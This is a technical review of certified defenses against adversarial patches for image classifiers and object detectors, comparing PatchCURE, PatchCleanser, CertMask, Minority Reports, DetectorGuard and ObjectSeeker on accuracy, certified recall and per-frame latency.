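De-randomized smoothing (DRS) also limits what each prediction can depend on, but it does this by hiding most of the image. A classifier labels many copies of the image, each showing only a narrow strip, and DRS outputs the most common label. Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP apply the same idea to vision transformers.

The formula above also gives the number of votes a patch can change. With strips 25 pixels wide at every position of a 299-pixel-wide image, a 42-pixel patch touches at most 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of the 299 strips. The winning label therefore needs a lead of more than 132 votes to be certified. If only two labels received votes, the winner would need at least 216 votes.

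These defenses are slow because every strip needs its own forward pass. Xiang, Wu and colleagues counted 920.9 billion operations per image for DRS, about as many as 224 passes of ResNet-50, or one for each column of pixels in a 224×224 image. The table gives the timings they measured, processing one image at a time, and accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. "Fast" and "robust" are two settings of the same defense.

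| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 11.5 ms |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 11.6 ms |
| DRS | 44.4% | 14.0% | 2,476.8 ms |
| Smoothed ViT, fast | 67.3% | 33.0% | 177.3 ms |
| Smoothed ViT, robust | 73.2% | 38.2% | 1,577.1 ms |
| ViP, fast | 75.3% | 38.3% | 174.2 ms |
| ViP, robust | 75.8% | 40.4% | 1,637.2 ms |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 1,593.9 ms |

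All the strip-voting defenses are slower than PatchCleanser's faster setting, which takes 82.7 ms, and none matches its 82.0% clean and 55.1% certified accuracy. The vision transformers greatly improved accuracy, but even the fast versions take more than five times the time available per frame.

The timings are less certain than the accuracies. Xiang, Wu and colleagues had no public code for ECViT, ViP or BagCert, so they rewrote the inference procedures and copied the accuracies from the original papers. For ECViT, they report a throughput of 2.25 images a second, which would be 444 ms per image, far from the table's latency. The PatchGuard paper reports 387.9 ms for a version of DRS, less than a sixth of the later figure. These discrepancies are too small to bring a strip-voting defense near 33.3 ms.

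### Masking the features instead of the image

PatchCURE combines PatchGuard's single pass with PatchCleanser's double masking, which tests masked copies in two rounds to find a label the patch cannot have influenced. If the masks are applied to the features after layer k instead of to the image, each mask requires rerunning only the layers after k rather than the whole network.

This would not be safe in an ordinary vision transformer. ViT-B divides a 224×224 image into 196 tokens of 16×16 pixels and processes them in 12 attention layers. In each layer, every token exchanges information with every other token. A patch that covers only a few tokens may therefore affect all 196 after one layer, and no small mask can then remove its influence.

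PatchCURE therefore restricts attention in the first k layers to groups of tokens. The main version uses seven strips, each two tokens (32 pixels) wide and as long as the image. In these layers, tokens exchange information only within their own strip, so a patch cannot affect a strip it doesn't touch. Other versions use strips one token wide or squares of 2×2 tokens. Later layers use normal attention, so they can still relate distant parts of the image.

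PatchCURE classifies an image in three steps:

1. It runs the first k layers once, with restricted attention, and stores the features.
2. It calculates how many strips a patch could have influenced. For a 32-pixel patch and 32-pixel strips, the formula gives ⌈(32 + 32 − 1) / 32⌉ = 2. A mask over two neighboring strips is sure to cover them, and seven strips have six such positions.
3. It runs the remaining layers on the six masked copies of the features. If the labels disagree, it adds second masks and applies PatchCleanser's rules to choose the answer.

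PatchCleanser's proof also works when the masks are applied to the grid of features instead of the image. If the remaining layers give the right label under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the answer.

Setting k = 12 leaves only an averaging step and a small linear classifier to repeat, and setting k = 0 masks the image itself, as PatchCleanser does. For values in between, the network runs the first k layers once and repeats the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues trained a network for each setting. They started from a ViT-B pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, then fine-tuned it while masking random features at layer k.

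Much of PatchCURE's improvement over PatchGuard comes from double masking. When Xiang, Wu and colleagues put PatchGuard's window deletion on the same restricted ViT, it reached 76.9% clean and 23.1% certified accuracy, while double masking reached 78.3% and 44.2% at almost the same speed. This is probably because PatchGuard's proof puts the right class at a disadvantage by comparing its score after two deletions with a rival's score after one, whereas double masking removes the same features for every class.

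### What each split layer costs

The table gives results for ImageNet with one square patch that covers 2% of the image and can be anywhere on it. The time is for a single image on an RTX A4000, and the last column is throughput in batches of four.

| Model | Split layer k | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | – | 83.7% | none | 7.5 ms | 191.7 |
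| PatchCURE, strips | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 10.3 ms | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, strips | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 13.8 ms | 109.0 |
| PatchCURE, strips | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 21.1 ms | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, strips | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 32.4 ms | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, strips | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 54.3 ms | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, squares | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 9.7 ms | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE, squares | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 433.3 ms | 2.0 |
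| PatchCleanser | – | 82.5% | 61.1% | 460.6 ms | 2.1 |

The k = 12 version with strips is about 45 times as fast as PatchCleanser, but its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower and its certified accuracy 16.9 points lower. It takes 2.8 ms longer than the undefended ViT-B and loses 5.4 points of clean accuracy. An undefended ViT-B with the same restricted attention has 79.4% clean accuracy, so the restriction accounts for 4.3 of the 5.4 points lost and the masking for the other 1.1.

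Lowering k from 12 to 6 recovers 3.5 points of clean accuracy and adds 22 ms. Lowering it from 6 to 0 adds another 22 ms but recovers only 0.4 points. Certified accuracy hardly depends on k, rising from 44.2% to 47.8% over the whole range. PatchCURE needs a different mask shape to raise it much further. A mask over two strips hides 29% of the tokens, and a pair of masks can hide 57%, which often removes the object. With 2×2 squares, one mask hides 8% and a pair at most 16%, and certified accuracy at k = 0 reaches 61.6%. But covering every patch position then requires 36 masks instead of 6, which is why this setting takes 433.3 ms.

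Another way to use the extra time is to run a bigger network. Xiang, Wu and colleagues applied k = 24 to ViT-Large, which has 24 layers, and got 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images a second. The smaller ViT-B at k = 9 performs about as well at the same speed and uses 516 MB of GPU memory instead of 1,203 MB. Their papers' tables give slightly different figures for the ViT-B model's certified accuracy, 46.7% and 46.2%.

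### Throughput matches, latency may not

At k = 12, PatchCURE's throughput is within 1% of the undefended ViT-B's, but its latency for a single image is 37% higher, even though both perform about 17.6 billion operations. Part of the extra latency comes from rearranging the tokens into groups and back, since the restricted ViT takes 9.2 ms even with no defense running. This rearranging probably adds less time per image when a GPU processes several images together.

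The size of the gap is uncertain. Xiang, Wu and colleagues also measured throughput with one image per batch and got 110.7 images a second for PatchCURE and 113.4 for ViT-B, or 9.0 and 8.8 ms per image, a difference of only 2%. The throughput test includes loading the data, and the researchers don't explain why the two measurements disagree. PatchCURE uses less than a third of the frame budget in both, so the uncertainty matters little for a single camera.

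The choice is harder for the slower versions. At 32.4 ms, the k = 6 version seems to just fit the 33.3 ms budget, but that leaves less than a millisecond for reading the camera and acting on the result. The 32.4 ms is also an average over clean images, most of which need only the first round of masking.

An attack can slow PatchCURE down, and operation counts give a rough estimate of how much. At k = 6, the average clean image takes 76.3 billion operations, equivalent to one pass through the first half of the network and 7.7 through the second. In a typical successful attack on the undefended model, one mask covers the patch and gives the right label while the other five give the attacker's. PatchCURE then needs six more tests, or 12 passes through the second half in total. If time grows in proportion to operations, the frame takes about 49 ms, which is too slow for a camera at 30 frames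 a second. At k = 9 the same attack would take about 29 ms, which is fast enough. At k = 12 the second round of tests adds almost no time, so an attacker cannot slow the system down much by making the labels disagree. For such a camera, k = 9 is therefore more realistic than k = 6, and k = 12 is the safest against delay.

### When the accuracy loss pays off

If an attack drives the undefended ViT-B's accuracy to zero, as assumed for PatchCleanser, the defense at k = 12 breaks even when 5.4 / (5.4 + 44.2), or 10.9%, of images are attacked. The break-even rate is 7.3% at k = 9, 3.8% at k = 6, and 1.9% for PatchCleanser. If an error under attack counts as much as 100 ordinary errors, the rate for k = 12 falls to 0.12%, or about four seconds of video per hour.

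PatchCleanser has the better break-even rate but can check only about one frame in 14. PatchCURE at k = 9 can process every frame, but it loses 2.5 points more clean accuracy and the share of images it certifies is 14.4 points lower. Which is safer depends on how long the same object stays in view and whether the system can wait for a slow second check.

Switching from an undefended ResNet-50 to PatchCURE at k = 9 would reduce clean accuracy by only 0.1 points, because PatchCURE's base model, ViT-B, is stronger than ResNet-50. Latency would rise from 11.8 to 21.1 ms.

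### Larger patches, longer patches and small symbols

PatchCURE's guarantee, like PatchCleanser's, holds only up to an assumed patch size. Assuming a larger patch from the start hurts the performance of the fast versions. Xiang, Wu and colleagues tested patches up to 192×192 pixels and found that the k = 12 version with strips was the most sensitive to size. The version with squares did better, and PatchCleanser did best.

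By the formula, a 64-pixel patch can influence three of the seven strips, so two masks can hide six of them and leave a single strip 32 pixels wide. For any patch wider than 65 pixels, each mask must cover four strips, so two masks can hide the whole image. The remaining layers then give every image the same label, which makes the certificate worthless. PatchCleanser still certifies 20.5% of images against a 112×112 patch.

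Strips also have trouble with long, thin patches. Metzen and Yatsura tested a version of DRS that votes on columns of CIFAR-10's 32×32 images. It performed well against square patches, but its certified accuracy fell close to zero against patches of 24×1 or 12×2 pixels, which cover about the same area as a 5×5 square. A thin patch across the image touches nearly every column. PatchCURE's strips have the same weakness. A band 224 pixels long and 4 pixels wide has a smaller area than a 32×32 square, but if it runs across the strips it touches all seven. The 44.2% figure applies only to patches that fit inside the square, and an attacker could print a long strip instead. Squares of 2×2 tokens confine a thin band better, but the masks would still have to change to cover it.

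Defending against two separate patches requires pairs of masks instead of single ones. With two 32×32 patches, the k = 12 version with squares reached 72.0% clean accuracy and 34.9% certified accuracy, compared with 46.8% certified accuracy for one patch. It still processed 164.6 images a second, because the extra masks only require rerunning the small final classifier.

Results also depend on the kind of image. At k = 6, PatchCURE certifies 70.3% of images on CIFAR-10 but only 33.8% on SVHN, a dataset of street photos of house numbers, even though clean accuracy on SVHN is 95.7%. A mask that hides 29% of the image can easily cover a digit. As with PatchCleanser on speed-limit signs, high clean accuracy is a poor predictor of how many answers survive the masks. Throughput for this version also varied with the dataset, from 33.5 to 44.4 images a second, probably because the masked labels disagree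 more often on some datasets than others.

All these times come from a workstation GPU. Xiang, Wu and colleagues describe their setting as closer to a cloud server than to an embedded computer, and leave embedded devices to future work. The 10.3 ms will differ on other hardware, but k = 12 may still run at nearly the speed of an undefended ViT-B.

### Certified classifiers since PatchCURE

No classifier from 2025 or 2026 with a recovery certificate and similar ImageNet accuracy appears to have a published speed measurement faster than PatchCURE's. Several newer methods improve accuracy or certify a different property.

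Lyu and colleagues compare their CertMask, which needs only one round of masking, with PatchCleanser, PatchGuard, DRS and Clipped BagNet, but not with PatchCURE. CertMask masks the input image, so every mask still requires a full forward pass. ViT-B reaches 200 images a second in large batches on the A4000, which allows only six full passes per frame. To keep up with one camera, a defense that masks the image would therefore need to use at most six masks, or a faster network or GPU.

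*PatchDEMUX* reports median times measured over 2,000 COCO images processed one at a time, but for a classifier that gives each image several labels. It applies PatchCleanser's procedure to every class and reuses the network's outputs between classes. It is still slower than single-label PatchCleanser, because a few classes can trigger the slow second round even when most do not.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the right label stays among a model's top few predictions, which is a weaker guarantee than certifying that it ranks first. Its ImageNet experiments use 224 altered copies of each image, so it has the same computing problem as DRS. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 82.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet, but for an alert-only certificate and a square patch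 covering 1% of the image, half the usual size. That result therefore doesn't show an advance over PatchCURE's 44.2%. PatchCURE can also certify more images by using an alert-only check in place of double masking.

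## Minority Reports and CertMask: one round of masks instead of two

Minority Reports and CertMask skip the second round of masks that PatchCleanser uses to resolve disagreements between labels. Minority Reports raises an alarm instead, and CertMask chooses a label by counting votes. Minority Reports' guarantee is valid but weaker than PatchCleanser's, and on ImageNet the alarm lowers clean accuracy by about nine points. CertMask's published accuracy is higher than PatchCleanser's, but its own formula implies about 17 times as many forward passes, and its proofs do not cover the vote count.

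### An alarm instead of an answer

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) protects a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image against a 5×5 patch by sliding a 7×7 gray square over it one pixel at a time and classifying every covered copy, which takes 26 × 26 = 676 passes. Because the square is two pixels larger than the patch, nine neighboring positions hide the patch completely. Their labels form a 3×3 block in the grid of labels, and the attacker cannot influence any of them.

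Every 3×3 block of labels votes for a class if all nine labels agree, and otherwise abstains. If all the votes are for one class, the defense returns that class, and if more than one class gets votes, it raises an alarm. A single wrong label on a clean image therefore does no harm, but a 3×3 block that agrees on a wrong label causes a false alarm.

If every block votes for the right class on the clean image, at least one block will still vote for it after an attacker adds a patch. A vote for any other class sets off the alarm, and if there is no such vote the answer is right, so the attacker can cause an alarm but not a wrong answer.

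This argument fails if a block abstains, because the patch could be in the place that block would have checked. The final version of the defense uses abstention to trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. A block votes only if its average confidence, leaving out the lowest of the nine values, exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes more blocks abstain, so fewer clean images cause alarms but fewer images are certified. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier alone was 92.5% accurate, one setting gave 92.4% clean and 43.8% certified accuracy, and another gave 78.8% clean and 77.6% certified accuracy. McCoyd and colleagues also found the defense extremely ineffective unless the classifier was trained on partly covered images.

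Moving the square one pixel at a time is impractical on larger images. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, the same rule would need 191 × 191 = 36,481 passes, or about three minutes at 200 images a second. McCoyd and colleagues suggest larger squares and longer steps for such images. The ImageNet version that Xiang, Wu and colleagues tested also simplifies the detection rule. It has no blocks or abstentions, and it raises an alarm whenever masked copies disagree.

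PatchGuard++, which Xiang and Mittal introduced in 2021, avoids most of the passes by masking features instead of pixels. It runs BagNet-33 once per image, then moves a mask over the resulting features and raises an alarm if any sufficiently confident masked prediction differs from the unmasked one. According to Xiang and Mittal, Minority Reports requires 100 times as much computation as PatchGuard++ on CIFAR-10.

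### Alert-only results on ImageNet

The table gives the results that Xiang, Wu and colleagues collected for one square patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCURE uses the alarm rule of Minority Reports in these results. The last column is the difference from the 83.7% clean accuracy of their undefended ViT-B.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (right answer or alarm) | Images per second | Clean cost (points) |
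|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViP | 74.6% | 74.6% | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| Minority Reports with a ViT | 74.3% | 74.3% | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| PatchCURE, strips, k = 12 | 64.7% | 64.7% | 196.8 | 19.0 |
| PatchCURE, squares, k = 12 | 59.5% | 59.5% | 166.5 | 24.2 |
| ScaleCert | 58.5% | 55.4% | not measured | 25.2 |
| PatchGuard++ | 49.8% | 49.8% | 151.1 | 33.9 |

In most rows the clean and certified figures are equal because they come from the same test. A clean image counts as correct only if every masked copy gets the right label, and that is also the condition for the certificate.

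These certified figures are not comparable with the recovery figures for PatchCleanser and PatchCURE because, as Li et al. point out in *ViP*, certified recovery is much harder than certified detection. For PatchCURE with strips at k = 12, replacing recovery with an alarm raises certified accuracy from 44.2% to 64.7% and lowers clean accuracy from 78.3% to 64.7%, at about the same speed.

Minority Reports, at 2.1 images a second, is hardly faster than PatchCleanser, because most clean images never reach PatchCleanser's second round. PatchCleanser loses only 1.2 points of clean accuracy, so that second round recovers most of the lost accuracy. An operator who runs PatchCleanser can also get the alarm without extra computation, by flagging every frame on which the first-round labels disagree while still using the recovered answer.

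PatchGuard++ has a confidence threshold like that of Minority Reports, and the best settings lie between the extremes. At a threshold of 0.8, Xiang and Mittal measured 62.9% clean and 28.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced clean accuracy by 2 points and raised certified accuracy by 11. Lowering it further to 0.3 reduced clean accuracy by another 4.8 points and raised certified accuracy by only 6.4. The equal figures in the table correspond to a threshold of zero, where the defense never abstains.

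### What nine points mean for a camera

False alarms account for much of the clean accuracy that an alert-only defense loses. Minority Reports loses 9.4 points, mostly on images that the undefended model labels correctly but that cause an alarm when masked. Its alarm rate on clean images is higher than 9.4%, because many images that the undefended model gets wrong also produce disagreement. The rate is at most 25.7%, the share of images without a unanimous correct label.

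If Minority Reports checked every frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second, and the frames were as hard to classify as ImageNet photographs, it would raise roughly three to eight false alarms a second. At its speed of 2.5 images a second, it could check only one frame in 12, but it would still raise a false alarm every few seconds. The fast PatchCURE version could check every frame, but it would raise between four and eleven false alarms a second.

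In real video, the alarms would cluster because successive frames are nearly identical. A fixed camera with an easy view might go hours without an alarm, while a camera with a difficult view might raise one on almost every frame. Waiting for several alarms in a row would not separate attacks from difficult scenes, because both persist across frames.

Attacks are also rare. If one frame in 10,000 contained a patch, an operator would see about 940 false alarms for each real one, even at the lower false alarm rate. Xiang and Mittal suggest that an autonomous vehicle could respond to an alarm by returning control to the driver. That might work if alarms came once a year, but not if they came several times a minute. Returning control would also let an attacker stop the automated driving with a patch that only makes the masked labels disagree.

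The break-even attack rate depends on the value of an alarm. If an alarm under attack counts as a right answer and the undefended model is always wrong under attack, Minority Reports raises average accuracy once 9.4 / (9.4 + 74.3), or 11.2%, of images contain a patch, compared with 1.9% for PatchCleanser. The break-even rate is almost six times as high even though counting alarms as right answers favors Minority Reports, which has the weaker guarantee. An alert-only defense is better suited to a system that can easily respond to an alarm, such as a door with face recognition that can ask for another image, than to one that must act on every frame.

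### CertMask's method and claims

Lyu and colleagues designed CertMask, published at AAAI 2026, to recover the right label from a single round of masks. Its number of passes therefore grows in proportion to the number of masks n, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with n². For one patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, they report 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy with a ViT, compared with 83.9% and 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Certifying 75.5% while losing 0.3 points of clean accuracy to the defense would be the best result in the field by a wide margin. MSGreedyCutout, the strongest other transformer-based defense in the paper's extended version, certifies 64.9%.

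The method places masks so that at least k of them cover any possible patch completely, a property called k-fold coverage. A mask of width M hides a patch of width P completely whenever the patch's center lies in the middle M − P pixels of the mask. For single coverage, it is enough to place the masks so that these middle regions tile the image without gaps. For k-fold coverage, CertMask writes k as a product, k = a × b, and packs the masks a times as densely in one direction and b times as densely in the other. On an image L pixels wide and high, the number of masks is

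⌈aL / (M − P)⌉ × ⌈bL / (M − P)⌉

The classifier labels every masked copy, and a rule with three cases picks the answer:

1. If all labels agree, CertMask returns that label.
2. If they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, it returns that class.
3. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

A strong attack might produce the second case. If the model correctly labels the k copies whose masks cover the patch, and the attacker controls the label of every other copy, the right label gets exactly k votes.

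### Linear cost, but in a much larger number

For the 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues use 48×48 masks and k = 3 × 2 = 6. The patch is 32 pixels wide, so M − P is 16, and the formula gives

⌈3 × 224 / 16⌉ × ⌈2 × 224 / 16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176

masks and as many forward passes, compared with PatchCleanser's 36 masks and average of about 68 passes. CertMask's cost is linear in n, but its n is 33 times as large. It runs all 1,176 passes on every image, close to the 1,296 that PatchCleanser needs in its worst case without reusing any results.

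Neither version of the paper reports a measured runtime, although the extended version lists the hardware, a server with eight RTX A6000 GPUs. At the 200 images a second that an undefended ViT-B reaches on an RTX A4000, 1,176 passes would take 5.9 seconds, compared with 0.46 seconds for PatchCleanser. One camera at 30 frames a second would need about 176 such cards. The fixed number of passes does prevent an attacker from slowing CertMask down by making the labels disagree, but PatchCleanser's challenger variant limits the delay with far less computation, using at most 71 passes.

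Larger masks reduce the number of masks needed. With 120×120 masks, the formula gives 8 × 6 = 48 masks for a 32-pixel patch. But Lyu and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell from about 76% with 40-pixel masks to about 62% with 120-pixel ones. When CertMask's computing time is similar to PatchCleanser's, its certified accuracy is therefore also about the same, leaving aside any question about what it certifies.

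The formula also gives more masks than necessary, because it allows the patch's center to be anywhere in the image, even at the edge, where half the patch would be outside. With 48-pixel masks and k = 1, it gives 14 × 14 = 196 masks, while PatchCleanser's rule covers every patch that fits in the image with 12 × 12 = 144.

### A vote that can elect the wrong label

The second case of the rule works only if the attacker makes the model misclassify every copy in which the patch is not fully covered. In an example with k = 1 and six masks, only mask 1 completely hides a patch on a stop sign. The table shows three possible outcomes.

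| Labels from masks 1 to 6 | Case that applies | CertMask's answer |
|---|---|---|
| stop, yield, yield, yield, yield, yield | "stop" appears exactly once | stop (right) |
| stop, stop, yield, yield, yield, yield | no class appears exactly once, so the most common wins | yield (wrong) |
| stop, stop, stop, yield, yield, speed limit | "speed limit" appears exactly once | speed limit (wrong) |

The attack in the second row succeeds even though it fools one fewer copy than the attack in the first. The third row is worse because the right label has the most votes but loses to a label with one vote.

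An ordinary attack would probably produce the second row. With k = 6 and 1,176 masks, neighboring masks are only five to eight pixels apart, so a mask just outside the group of six can still hide more than 80% of the patch. The classifier will often give the right label with so little of the patch visible. If it does so for just one such masked copy, the right label has seven votes instead of exactly six, and the most common label wins. That could be the attacker's label, with up to 1,169 votes.

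The masks themselves can also make the count wrong, because the theorems guarantee *at least* k covering masks, while the rule checks for *exactly* k. When the edges of a patch line up with the edges of a mask, up to 12 of the 48-pixel masks cover the patch. The right label then gets more than six votes, even if the attacker controls every other copy.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose six masks give the labels A, B, B, B, B, B. The true label could be A, with mask 1 covering the patch and the attacker changing the other five labels to B. Or the true label could be B, with mask 2 covering the patch and the attacker changing the label from mask 1 to A. The six labels are the same in both cases, so whichever label a rule chooses, it is wrong in one of them. PatchCleanser tells the two cases apart with a second round of masks, while Minority Reports raises an alarm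 instead of choosing.

The proofs in the extended version do not exclude these failures, because none of them shows that the vote returns the right label. They establish when a mask covers a patch, how many masks k-fold coverage needs, and how close CertMask's layouts come to that number. Lyu and colleagues describe the computation for certification as linear, which means that the check uses one pass per mask. Such a check can show that the classifier is right under each mask alone, but not under every pair of masks, which PatchCleanser's proof requires.

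The 75.5% figure is therefore comparable with the alert-only results of Minority Reports (74.3%) and ViP (74.6%) but not with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, so the reported gain of 13.4 points disappears. CertMask has no alarm, so as published it doesn't deliver the alert-only guarantee either. An operator could obtain that guarantee by replacing the vote with an alarm whenever labels disagree, but the result would be Minority Reports with more masks. Clean accuracy would then fall from 84.5% to about 75.5%, so neither version achieves both headline numbers.

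Lyu and colleagues report about 66.8% certified accuracy against a 130-pixel patch, which is hard to reconcile with their test of mask sizes. Masks for that patch must be at least 130 pixels wide, but in the test, certified accuracy had already fallen to about 62% at 120 pixels.

### Why clean accuracy rises with k

Lyu and colleagues also varied k for a patch covering 3% of the image, with 56×56 masks. The mask counts below are calculated by applying their formula to a 39-pixel patch.

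| k | Masks | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 82.0% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 378 | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 560 | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| 4 | 729 | 83.4% | 74.9% |
| 5 | 924 | 83.8% | 75.7% |
| 6 | 1,080 | 84.5% | 74.0% |

CertMask attributes the rise in clean accuracy to each pass hiding less of the image, claiming that "higher k reduces the number of masks per image". But its formula gives more than five times as many masks at k = 6 as at k = 1, and every pass hides the same 56×56 square whatever k is. According to an appendix to the extended version, a larger k raises runtime and energy use, which is consistent with the formula.

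The voting rule is a likelier explanation. At k = 1, a single mask that hides an important part of a clean object can produce a wrong label that appears exactly once, and the rule then returns that label even though all the other copies voted differently. At k = 6, a wrong label needs exactly six votes to win this way, which should happen less often.

A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues supports this. It repeats the single-coverage masks six times in the same places instead of shifting them. Identical masked copies get identical labels, so a lone bad mask again gets exactly k votes. With the ViT, this layout has 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy, the same as k = 1, but takes more computing time.

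## ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard: guarantees for object detectors

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified defenses for object detectors. Both lower clean AP by less than 1.5 points on the datasets their developers tested, but their guarantees cover fewer than half of objects when the patch is on the object. ObjectSeeker protects more objects than DetectorGuard but runs the detector 121 times per image by default.

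### Why detectors are harder to certify

PatchCleanser can compare the labels of masked copies because a classifier returns one label per image. A detector returns a list of boxes, and the lists for two masked copies of a street scene rarely match, because one mask may hide a pedestrian while another cuts a car in half. The defense therefore has to work out which boxes from different copies show the same object. Merging too few boxes leaves duplicates that count as false detections and lower AP, while careless merging allows an attacker to add a false box that absorbs a real one.

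The guarantee is also per object rather than per image. In a photograph of five people, a defense might guarantee detection of two. Researchers report certified recall, the share of annotated objects that the defense can prove no allowed patch will hide.

This share depends on where the patch may be, so both defenses have separate figures for patches far from the object, close to it, and over it. An attacker who can put the patch anywhere will put it over the object, which means only the over-the-object figure is comparable with the certified accuracies of PatchCleanser and PatchCURE. The same figure applies to a patch printed on clothing.

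Both guarantees cover only hiding attacks, in which a patch makes the detector miss an object. They don't cover patches that make the detector draw boxes around objects that don't exist.

### DetectorGuard: an alarm for overlooked objects

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, left the detector unchanged and added a robust classifier that checks whether it has overlooked something. The classifier uses BagNet-33, a network with small receptive fields like the one in PatchGuard. The defense has three steps:

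1. The ordinary detector produces its boxes.
2. BagNet turns the image into a 48×48 grid of features. A window of 8×8 features slides over the grid, and the classifier decides at each position whether the window shows an object or background. The results form a map of places where an object seems to be.
3. The defense erases the map under every box from the detector. If a large cluster remains, it raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes.

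There are 41 × 41 = 1,681 window positions, so a classifier that mistook background for an object in 1% of them would make about 17 mistakes per image. DetectorGuard reduces such mistakes by ignoring weak evidence and scattered points. It also raises no alarm when the detector finds an object that the classifier misses. Xiang and Mittal could therefore tune the classifier to miss many objects instead of raising false alarms, which is why a weak classifier lowers clean AP so little.

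To certify an object, DetectorGuard assumes that the patch removes all the evidence in every feature it can touch. If a cluster still remains on the object for every allowed patch position, either the detector draws a box there or DetectorGuard raises an alarm.

But the box can have any class. If a pedestrian stands in front of a bus, the box around the bus can erase the pedestrian's part of the map. The detector could then miss the pedestrian without triggering an alarm, and the guarantee would still hold because the bus's box covers part of the pedestrian.

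The table gives clean AP at an overlap of one half and the share of clean images that cause a false alarm. Xiang and Mittal measured false alarms at the confidence threshold where the detector finds 60% of objects on COCO and 80% on both PASCAL VOC (a photograph dataset with 20 object classes) and KITTI (a driving dataset). The single-GPU times are sums of the parts they timed, and they don't name the GPU.

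| Dataset and detector | AP, undefended | AP, defended | False alarms | Time, undefended | Time, one GPU | Time, two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOv4 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 4.0% | 54.0 ms | 102.7 ms | 54.2 ms |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 90.0 | 89.6 | 2.9% | 80.9 ms | 129.6 ms | 81.1 ms |
| COCO, YOLOv4 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 1.6% | 55.2 ms | 120.7 ms | 65.5 ms |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 66.7 | 66.5 | 0.9% | 79.4 ms | 144.9 ms | 79.7 ms |
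| KITTI, YOLOv4 | 93.1 | 92.4 | 1.7% | 55.8 ms | 100.8 ms | 56.2 ms |

The false-alarm rate is a better guide to the cost than AP. AP also counts low confidence thresholds, where the detector reports more boxes and leaves less of the map unexplained. At 30 frames a second, the 1.6% rate on COCO would mean about one false alarm every two seconds, far fewer than Minority Reports would raise.

On one GPU, DetectorGuard takes roughly twice as long as the detector alone. With two GPUs, the detector and the classifier run in parallel, which removes almost all of the extra time. All of these setups exceed the 33.3 ms frame budget, as do the undefended detectors on this hardware.

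However, the guarantee covers few objects. With YOLOv4 and a 32×32 patch on a 416×416 image (0.6% of the pixels), certified recall on VOC is 24.6% for patches far from the object, 18.6% for patches close to it and 7.5% for patches over it. On COCO, it is 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images raises the VOC figures to only 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%, so the robust classifier is the bottleneck.

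### ObjectSeeker: half the image at a time

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, published at IEEE S&P 2023, removed the robust classifier and used only the ordinary detector. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, black out everything on one side and run the detector on what remains. Then do the same with the other side blacked out.
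3. Run the detector once on the whole image.
4. Discard each box from a masked copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the whole image.
5. Group the remaining boxes that largely cover one another, and return one box for each group.

Each of the 2k lines produces two masked copies, so the detector runs 4k + 1 times per image. With the default k = 30, that is 121 runs.

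On a clean image, the whole-image run finds most objects, and step 4 removes the duplicate boxes from the masked copies. The usual overlap measure would not work for this step. If a masked copy shows only the front half of a motorbike, for example, the half's box overlaps the full box by just 50%, even though it lies entirely inside the full box. When an attack makes the whole-image run miss an object, step 4 has no full box to compare with the masked copies' boxes, so it keeps them in the output.

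Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker doesn't require an operator to guess the patch's size or shape, because any line that misses the patch gives a copy of the image without it. Xiang and colleagues tested patches covering 1% of the image, with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16. Across these shapes, certified recall hardly changed for patches far from or close to the object, and varied between 16.8% and 21.3% for patches over it. Long, thin patches, which defeat PatchCURE's strips, are therefore not especially hard for ObjectSeeker.

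### Why an attacker cannot discard the right box

The proof starts from a masked copy that hides the whole patch. The attacker cannot influence the boxes in that copy but can add false boxes to the whole-image run to make step 4 discard a good box from the copy.

Suppose the good box has an area of 100 pixels, of which 10 lie outside the real object, and the object has an area of 200 pixels. A false box can remove the good one only if it has the same class and covers more than 60 of the good box's pixels. At most 10 of those are outside the object, so the false box must cover more than 50 of the object's 200 pixels, or over a quarter. The object is therefore still detected, but by the false box. Step 5 is also safe because merging boxes never reduces the area they cover.

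An object counts as certified if such a good box exists for every allowed patch position. By default, the final box only has to cover some part of the object, a loose standard that a box around the whole image would also meet. On KITTI, ObjectSeeker certifies 82.3% of objects against far patches but finds only 80% on clean images, where a detection needs an overlap of one half.

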